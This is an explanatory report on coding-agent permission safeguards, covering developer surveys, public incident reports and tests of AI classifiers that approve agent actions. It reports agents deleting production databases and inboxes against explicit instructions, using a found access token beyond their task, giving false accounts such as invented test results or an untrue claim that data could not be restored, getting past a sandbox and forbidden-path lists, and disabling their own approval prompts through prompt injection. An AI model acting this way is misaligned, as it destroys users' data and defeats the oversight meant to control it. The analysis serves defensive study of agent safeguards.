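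Interruptions are also a weak substitute for approval when an action is dangerous, because a destructive command can finish before anyone reacts. Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says in a headline that they "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic sampled 500,000 interruptions and used Claude to classify the reasons. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing a harmful action was not among Anthropic's five listed reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented one.

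The study also found less human involvement in harder tasks. On Anthropic's API, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in highly complex ones. These estimates also came from Claude, and Anthropic treats them as upper limits because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

### Which requests developers read

Two surveys published in late 2026 asked developers how they treat permission requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

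In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Some looked at only one part, such as the file name or the command.

Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share for any single type was much smaller, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Most developers were therefore lax about at least one type of action, but the types differed from one developer to another.

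Developers check permission requests more carefully when they look risky or unexpected. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents did so for requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so for unexpected requests. More than half said they would never grant full system privileges, and 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data.

Nearly all of the developers (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only permissions. This preference is sensible for source code but dangerous as a general rule, because a command that only reads can still expose a login key. Players of Wauters's game often missed this kind of threat.

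In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Anthropic's records of interruptions and the high rejection rate for plans are consistent with this pattern. Risky commands may be less common than misunderstandings, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that developers care less about risk.

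### Code review, known incidents and approval

Wu and colleagues found little sign that developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully also reviewed its actions carefully, although the team had expected this might be true. Among developers who checked all or most of the agent's code with care, 61% often let one or more types of action through without examining them closely, compared with 67% of the others. With about 100 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

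Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of an agent's changes, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Most permission prompts offer no comparable view of what a command will do.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

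The survey cannot establish that learning about incidents makes people careless, because it took place at one point in time. Some developers may have approved carelessly first and learned about the dangers from the results. The question also covered problems unrelated to permissions, such as passwords written into generated code, and only 46 people in the comparison knew of no incident or worrying practice. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed reported becoming more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

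Wu and colleagues compared the autonomy developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning, with their approval habits and use of safeguards. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more without close review. Other safeguards could make lighter review reasonable, but these developers were not noticeably better protected. None of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguards showed a reliable association in either direction.

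Most developers (63%) reported requiring approval or a warning before risky actions, which was the most common safeguard. This safeguard protects only developers who read what they approve. Just over half restricted the agent's access, and 20% logged or audited its actions.

Developers also do not adjust an agent's freedom much for different types of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the autonomy ratings, while differences between types of work explained only 2.1%. Wu and colleagues suggest that products may encourage this, because many set permissions for a whole session or project.

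### Fatigue and deadlines

The interviews by Salerno and colleagues help explain why people who know the risks still approve without reading. Some said they gradually lost interest. One had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar things, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said reviewing requests defeated the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

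Deadlines had a similar effect. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushed.

Others had relaxed more out of trust. Some had seen the agent perform reliably several times, and some were working in a sandbox that limited the damage it could do. The product's records don't show whether a developer clicked "allow" because of trust, fatigue or a deadline.

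Some systems use past approvals to predict what a user will want. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval should not by itself count as a stable preference. An approval given in a hurry may not reflect what the same person would choose with time to think. "Don't ask again" has the same problem, because the rule it creates can outlast the deadline that prompted it.

Denials are also ambiguous. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether this approach stayed within the limits they had meant to set. Salerno and colleagues propose letting users specify whether they are refusing one command or every way of achieving the same result.

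### How reliable the surveys are

Both teams relied on self-reports and did not observe anyone approving a request. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true rates of careless approval are probably higher than the surveys suggest. The answers to Salerno and colleagues may reflect this tendency, since about 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, although fewer than half had said they read the requests carefully.

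Both studies are limited by how they recruited participants. Salerno and colleagues used professional contacts, social media and online forums, which may attract people with strong opinions about permissions. Half of their interviewees worked in Sweden. Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 64% of their respondents lived in the United States.

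Wu and colleagues also had to discard most of their responses, keeping 203 of 583. The largest group removed was 251 responses completed in under 13 minutes, a cutoff the researchers chose after examining completion times. All 251 came from the LinkedIn group. Such screening is sensible when people can earn $6 by having a bot fill in a survey, but it may also have removed honest developers who answer quickly, and perhaps read prompts quickly too. The main results were in the same direction in the LinkedIn and Prolific groups, which makes it less likely that the screening produced them.

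Wu and colleagues did not ask whether developers used allow rules, and this gap is harder to correct. Developers who use these rules to exempt routine commands from approval see mostly unusual requests, so approving those without close review is more worrying than approving harmless ones.

In both the surveys and the usage records, developers rely less on step-by-step approval as they gain experience, and they intervene more often to redirect the work than to stop something dangerous. Neither source can show how often developers approve harmful commands in daily work.

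### Carelessness or a reasonable response

Disabled safeguards can look like carelessness. Many users have rules that let an agent run any Python program, and those who grant more autonomy do not appear to compensate with other protections. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described their approach as "cross[ing] my fingers".

Many of the same facts also fit the explanation that developers are responding reasonably to badly designed prompts. By Herley's reasoning, a warning is worth heeding only if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the effort. A prompt prevents a loss only when the user notices the danger. Someone who catches about one harmful command in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, gets only about a seventh of the possible benefit but is still interrupted by every prompt. That person loses little protection by turning prompts off.

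The alternatives have often been inconvenient too. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but demanding to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs access to the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. Bypass mode, by contrast, needs no maintenance. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, recalled compiling lists of approved commands by hand and then having Claude Code reject commands that were chained together.

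*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) is a set of customer stories that Anthropic published to promote its classifier, and they are not a representative sample. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, hated approving prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip them. One engineer built a program that sent each action to a small AI model, approved the routine 90% automatically and passed sensitive requests to a person. At the payroll company Gusto, an engineer who normally uses auto mode checks each action by hand when working on production systems. Both engineers wanted fewer interruptions but kept human review for work where a mistake would do the most harm.

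It is unclear how many developers behave this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which suggests that people take other protections into account. Wu and colleagues found no link between autonomy and the use of safeguards. Both findings could be true if developers grant permission more readily inside a sandbox, but the most permissive developers are no more likely than others to use one.

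Poor design explains better than carelessness why so many people avoid prompts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, a gap that carelessness alone would not easily explain. Many developers also want firm limits. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make people give agents more autonomy, 34% of the responses called for limits such as permissions, security safeguards and protection for sensitive data. One developer wanted to decide exactly what the agent could reach "without having to supervise every action".

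Even when developers have a good reason to avoid prompts, the rule they use instead can be too broad. A developer tired of approving test runs could allow only the test command, whereas a rule allowing all Python code grants far more access than the task needs. Such a rule also tends to stay in place after it is no longer needed, much like the disabled certificate checks that app developers forgot to restore. Claude Code ignores the broadest allow rules in auto mode but leaves them in the settings file, and Anthropic notes that they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. An old rule that lets Python programs run without a prompt may therefore take effect again when a developer leaves auto mode to check sensitive work by hand.

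## Incident reports and their causes

Usage records and surveys show how developers set permissions, but not which failures lead to lost files or leaked passwords. To study those failures, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, which are public bug reports attached to a software project. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

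The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents, which had confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated an attack. The other 83 were weaknesses, flaws that nobody had shown to cause harm. The team labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's work. They don't report how often the two sets of labels agreed, so small differences between the counts mean little.

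### What the agents damaged

Agents overwrote files in 44% of the 207 incidents and exploits, deleted files in 39%, and leaked secrets such as passwords and login keys in the remaining 17%. In some of the overwriting cases, agents replaced working code with placeholders or emptied files while trying to edit them. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where a developer's version control usually can't undo it.

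Of the cases where recoverability was known, 40% could not be fully recovered. The loss was total in 23% and partial in 17%, as when an agent discarded work the user had not yet committed. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair.

Users noticed the incident immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. One agent erased a file's contents and then reported that no problems had occurred.

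### Overlapping causes

Zhong and colleagues traced the causes of all 290 reports, including the 83 without demonstrated harm, to three roles: the model, the harness, and the user who was supposed to review the action.

| Role | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168 reports) | Action did not match what the user wanted | 130 |
| | Model did not follow an instruction | 56 |
| | Prompt injection | 21 |
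| Harness (218 reports) | Fixed policy did not suit the task | 130 |
| | Shell command went around a built-in tool's policy | 77 |
| | Filter read the command and not its effect | 52 |
| | Sandbox was too strict or too loose for the work | 41 |
| User review (105 reports) | Actions approved automatically | 80 |
| | Prompt was uninformative | 31 |

The totals for the three roles add up to 491, so more than 100 reports must involve at least two of them. In one, a Cursor agent ran a Windows deletion command with faulty quotation marks and wiped more than 350 GB from a user's drive. The model made the mistake, but the user had switched on Cursor's protections against deleting files and against touching files outside the project, and neither stopped the deletion, which went through the shell.

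The harness appears in more reports than the model, but the published totals do not show which contributed to harm more often. Many of the 83 reported weaknesses are complaints about the permission system itself, such as a Codex extension that kept asking about every edit after the user had chosen "Allow every time". If all 83 involved the harness, it would have contributed to only 135 of the 207 incidents and exploits, while the model could have contributed to as many as 168.

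In 80 of the 105 reports that involved user review, the harness had approved actions automatically. Better wording would not have helped in those cases because the user saw no prompt. The uninformative prompts in 31 reports could mislead even a careful user. For example, one Codex prompt hid everything after `&&` in a chained command. The taxonomy has no separate category for clear prompts that users approved without reading, the failure Anthropic's experiment was designed to detect.

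Strict controls also caused problems. Codex's sandbox blocked common test programs on macOS, so users turned off all of its protections. A Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Enforced limits sometimes failed too. A blog post in the collection describes Claude Code getting past a list of forbidden paths, a sandbox and a kernel-level restriction to finish its task.

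### Instructions that were lost or ignored

Of the 56 reports in which the model did not follow an instruction, 38 involved an instruction that it ignored and 28 involved an instruction that was lost from its context when the harness condensed a long session. A better model might fix the first problem, but no model can follow an instruction that is missing from its context. Two widely reported cases, one involving email and the other a database, illustrate the difference.

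Summer Yue is director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta (Fortune, 2026). In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting messages anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation and a screenshot of the conversation. Over about three minutes she asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, while it continued to run commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

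Yue had used the same instruction successfully on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to condense the session, which removed the instruction. The test could not have revealed this problem because the small inbox never triggered condensing.

The only safeguard Yue describes was the instruction she had typed. It resembled a confirmation step, but, as Yan also notes, nothing outside the model enforced it. A harness that paused every deletion for approval would have given her a chance to refuse, although a large inbox could have produced many prompts. A credential that let the agent read mail but not delete it would have prevented the loss even after the instruction was gone.

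The other case happened in July 2025 at Replit, a service on which people build apps with an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded the business-software community SaaStr, had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code, then ran destructive commands on the live database after some of its queries came back empty.

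Repeating the instruction did not help, and the agent had direct access to the live data throughout. The development database was the same one the published app used, though SaaStr had assumed they were separate. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that he then recovered it manually.

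Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation addresses the incident most directly. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, while the published app uses a separate production database. An agent that ignored a code freeze would then damage test data, provided it had no other route to the production database.

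### A token that could delete the database

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the database.

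The agent searched the computer's files and found a Railway access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Railway's server also accepted it for deletions, and a single request deleted the production data in nine seconds. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours. Customers arrived to collect vehicles from car-rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

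Written rules again did not stop the agent. Crane quotes one that prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but it referred specifically to Git and, read literally, did not cover deleting a storage volume. Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation fits the events, but the agent wrote it afterwards, when Crane asked for one, and it may be no more reliable than the Replit agent's statement that the data could not be restored.

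Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Server-side authorization worked in the sense that Railway checked the token and found that it permitted the request, but the token permitted far too much because it covered everything in the customer's account. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab listed narrower kinds, down to a single project or environment, but conceded that the token creation page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the broadest access.

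A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab describes the ordinary tokens as limiting where the holder can act, and mentions limits on kinds of action only for third-party apps that use a separate login system. A token confined to staging would have protected production, but the domains probably belonged to the production project, and a token confined to that project could still have deleted its database. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains.

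Railway already had a safeguard that would have limited the damage, but it did not apply to deletions made through the API, which the agent used. When someone deleted a volume through the company's website, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying it, and the user could cancel during that time. Deletions through the API took effect immediately. People mostly used the website, while agents, whose deletions most needed the delay, mostly used the API.

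Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes. After Crane had restored a three-month-old copy of the PocketOS data, Railway also recovered the data from backups it keeps for disasters such as the loss of a data centre.

Crane wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself. He suggested making the user type the volume's name, but an agent that can find a token can do that too. His other suggestion, approval by text message or email, would work only if the agent could not read those messages.

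### Malware that turned off the prompts

In August 2025, attackers inserted malicious code into published versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects. The malware looked for AI agents installed on the developer's computer and started them with their own bypass flags, so they would search for secrets without asking for permission. Zhong and colleagues cite the compromise among recent attacks that targeted coding agents through a project's dependencies.

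The prompts that normally restrained these agents were friction controls, and malware running in the developer's account could turn them off just as the developer could. Removing the bypass flags would have helped only a little, because such malware can usually read the same files without an agent. Installing the package in a sandbox without access to the developer's credentials would have prevented both the malware and any agent it started there from reading them.

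An agent can also turn off its own approval prompts. In a GitHub Copilot vulnerability listed in the US catalogue, hidden instructions led the agent to edit a settings file, which it could do without asking, and switch on the mode that skips approval. A narrow fix would have worked in this case, because a harness that blocks the agent from changing its own permission settings closes this route regardless of the hidden instructions.

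### A prompt that stopped a deletion

Cases in which a permission prompt prevented harm are rare in the collection. In one, a user asked Copilot to move a file, and Copilot proposed deleting the entire folder. The command did not run, presumably because the user read the prompt and declined.

Two other reports show the same kind of control failing. A Claude Code user approved every use of `rm -rf`, which deletes folders and their contents, during a session without reading the prompts. The agent was using it on configuration files. A Gemini CLI user clicked "allow always" while the agent was installing packages, and the agent later deleted the documents, downloads and desktop files in the user's home directory.

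All three users had a prompt available. Friction was enough for the Copilot user, who apparently used the prompt, but the second user clicked through and the third opted out of later prompts. For those two, a limit on which folders the agent could delete from would have worked without their attention. Such a limit may still let the agent delete files inside the project, and the folder that Copilot proposed to delete could well have been there.

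### What incident reports cannot measure

Public reports are good evidence of how controls fail but poor evidence of how often. Someone who loses a home directory has a reason to post about it, while someone who denies a prompt and carries on working usually doesn't. Reports about sandboxes have the same bias, because users complain when a sandbox blocks a test run but may never learn that it blocked a theft.

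Failures that users don't notice are probably missing as well, because a victim has to discover a failure before reporting it. In 8% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could establish the user's awareness, the affected person never noticed. Those reports came from security researchers, and most involved credentials that left the machine silently.

The lack of a denominator matters most when comparing settings. Let *s* be the share of harmful incidents that occur with prompts off, and *b* the share of all sessions run that way. The risk per session with prompts off, relative to the risk with them on, is then:

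relative risk = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. With those figures, the formula gives a relative risk of 1.14. Taken at face value, that would mean turning off every prompt made a session only 14% more dangerous.

That conclusion would be unjustified because the two percentages measure different things. The 28% covers 13 products and includes reports without any harm, while the 25% comes from one product and counts only sessions that began in bypass mode. The result also depends heavily on who reports. Users who chose a flag named "dangerously" may be too embarrassed to file a bug report. If they reported their losses half as often as others, the true ratio would be about 2.3. The data are not enough to determine which ratio is closer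 to the truth.

Comparisons between products are also unreliable. Claude Code accounts for a third of the reports, but it has a busy public issue tracker, and Zhong and colleagues did not adjust for the number of users. GitHub numbers a project's issues in order, and about half of the Claude Code reports have numbers above 32,000, in a range from roughly 3,500 to 35,000. The sample is therefore weighted towards complaints from shortly before collection ended in March 2026. Cursor and Anthropic made classifiers the default reviewer later that year, so these reports provide little evidence of how often the newer arrangement fails.

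## Tests of AI models that approve actions in place of users

Most evidence of how often permission classifiers err comes from tests. Vendors ran or commissioned many of these, and the vendor results look far better than the independent ones. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the classifiers had to recognise.

### How Claude Code's classifier decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier does not review read-only tool calls, actions that match a narrow allow rule, or edits inside the project folder. Anthropic exempts the edits because developers can inspect and undo them through version control. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, and file operations outside the project folder.

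For each of these actions, the harness sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also leaves out tool outputs, the text returned by files, web pages and commands. A separate detector scans those outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like prompt injection.

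Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When it included the explanations and outputs, the classifier got worse at catching out-of-scope actions. The classifier missed the fewest of these actions when it received only the tool calls, but it also blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

The classifier doesn't receive tool outputs, so if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts by other means. By August 2026, the classifier received the state of the repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and it checked whether a push would go to a public or private destination.

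The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. After checking for exceptions, the classifier considers what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" is not supposed to authorize deleting a whole batch of them.

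The model decides in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to lean towards blocking. If it approves the action, the action runs. If not, the model reasons about the same information before giving a final verdict. Only the few actions that seem suspicious go through this slower second stage.

After the classifier blocks an action, the harness also tells the agent not to work around the decision. Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so an agent cannot pursue a result indefinitely while the classifier keeps blocking it.

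### OpenAI's reviewer in Codex

Codex's reviewer judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits and a few other actions that would otherwise wait for a person, such as some calls to outside tools. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

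The reviewer is a Codex agent, and it receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it normally gets tool outputs and the main agent's visible messages but not its hidden reasoning, and the reviewer can run its own read-only checks. It should therefore be better able to tell what a command will affect, but it may also read text that an attacker wrote.

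The two products also treat user consent differently. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorized. The reviewer can therefore approve a low-risk action on weak evidence that the user wanted it.

Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one denied action for a single retry. The reviewer receives that approval but may still deny the retry.

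### Error rates published by the vendors

In March 2026, Anthropic reported results for its classifier on three sets of actions. It used one set, 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, to measure false blocks. The classifier's first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the benign calls, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%.

The second set contained 52 real out-of-scope actions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. The first stage alone would have missed 6.6%, so the reasoning that removed most of the false blocks also let more dangerous actions through. The third set contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and the classifier missed 5.7% of them.

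The second set has only 52 cases, so its true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic found these cases in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The set therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, it counted a user's request to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, as consent to a force-push, which overwrites history on the server. Anthropic had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The company considered auto mode a substantial improvement on bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

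OpenAI tested its reviewer mainly on synthetic cases. The reviewer caught 90.3% of out-of-scope actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload files. When Trębacz and colleagues also included injections that attempted destructive deletions or data tampering, the share of injections caught fell to 90.2%, though they thought most of the additional actions it missed were not serious enough to block.

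The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved. This shows that it rarely interrupts work, but user approval is weak evidence that a request was safe.

Counts of blocked actions are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto included a classifier denial, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But with a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with just 26 benign actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one denial, so most of the denials at Gusto could be mistakes.

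### Commissioned attack tests

Anthropic also hired outside companies to attack its classifier and published the results in August. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

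The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old version had missed. It also missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This total includes attacks that Anthropic used to improve the classifier, so the result on unseen attacks is better evidence that it will handle new ones. Anthropic warns that 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

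Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Of the 720 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 42 (5.83%) succeeded.

Anthropic's perfect score is weak evidence for its classifier because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. In bypass mode, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded, or about two in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. With Codex's checks off, 19.03% of attacks succeeded. OpenAI's reviewer was associated with a fall of more than two-thirds in that rate, which is clearer evidence that the reviewer is useful.

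The comparison between vendors has other limits. Trajectory Labs connected both products to the browser through its own software, so it did not test the protections in either vendor's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### Harm in flagged sessions

To examine whether a classifier reduces harm in everyday work, which attack tests can't show, Anthropic studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

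These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the overall risk of using each mode. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. About six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would then involve serious harm, even though auto mode has the lower percentage. Auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm if its sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. If they were flagged less often than manual ones, its advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest. Anthropic does not report the flagging rates.

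Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual review for sensitive work, so users who follow that advice will have more chances to damage something important while in manual mode. A fair comparison would assign the mode at random, or at least compare similar tasks.

### Requests with unstated limits

Independent researchers have concentrated on the harder problem of commands that look ordinary and are wrong only because of whom or what they affect. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests for routine maintenance. The tasks were deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Some requests named the exact target, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". An answer key listed what the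 agent was allowed to change in each case.

The requests were run through Claude Code's auto mode in April 2026, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected something outside the permitted set. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0%.

The classifier never reviewed edits to files in the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all attempted changes and 51 of the misses. In the benchmark, some of these files represented live jobs and stored objects, so editing them counted as changing the jobs and objects themselves. That makes the gap more serious than in a typical software project, where source code edits are easy to reverse. The gap still matters for teams that manage servers through files in a project folder.

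Even among the actions it reviewed, the classifier allowed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% in bypass mode. Ji and colleagues stress that their miss rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

Coding agents often make mistakes when they guess what a vague instruction means. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on a larger set of vague instructions, with approval turned off, in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the product and model. Unclear targets caused most of the wrong-target errors. Signs that a mistake would have serious consequences barely made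 the agents less likely to act.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the AmPermBench tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three classifiers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively, and blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of authorized ones. Codex and Qwen Code thus blocked authorized actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones, but these differences could be due to chance.

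Each product reviewed its own agent's work, so the products judged different actions and their figures cannot be used to rank them. The Codex setup was also unusual because its reviewer had to approve any command that changed something, even inside the sandbox, where Codex normally lets such commands run.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the rule that each of the 143 out-of-scope actions had broken. For 132, the rule appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool output. For example, a user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but doesn't say that it may delete only the user's own files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the classifier allows the deletion.

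More capable models did not solve the problem of missed out-of-scope actions. With a stronger OpenAI model, the Codex reviewer missed 82 of 84, up from 77, and a stronger Qwen model missed 26 of 35, up from 25. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from ten of 24 to one because the model refused all second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. False blocks on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

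A model's failure to answer can easily be mistaken for good judgement. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that one small model gave no usable decision on about three-quarters of 160 requests when asked for a structured explanation. Each failure stopped the action, so a simple count of prevented harm would have given the model credit for it.

### Stating the scope

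To test whether the missing rules were the cause, Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request and submitted the same recorded actions again. The sentence gave the conditions for permitted targets without listing the targets. For example, it might permit deleting only files in the development environment that belonged to a particular person and project.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
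|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell in all three products, so the classifiers had become better at telling the actions apart and not simply stricter. (The first column differs slightly from the original runs because the models do not always give the same answer twice.)

Some of the remaining misses occurred because the classifiers lacked information. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identifier, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier query. In a separate test that used the same procedure for several models, stating the scope reduced misses from 58% to 9%, and also adding tool outputs reduced them to 2%. Without a stated scope, the outputs did not help overall. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague is useful only if the classifier also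 knows that colleagues' files are off limits.

Once the scope was stated, Codex's reviewer usually recognised when an action was poorly authorized, but sometimes approved it anyway. In one run it blocked all 46 such actions that it considered high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, usually noting that the damage would be small or reversible. A company can reasonably choose that policy, but users who state a limit may expect Codex to enforce it regardless of the risk.

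Stating the scope helped the agents even more than the classifiers. When Yang and colleagues ran all 128 tasks again with the scope stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks with the correct final result rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code reached only 49%, partly because it kept attempting file writes that were denied.

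This is close to a best case because the researchers took each scope statement from the answer key, so it was always correct and complete. In practice, a user would have to think of the limits in advance.

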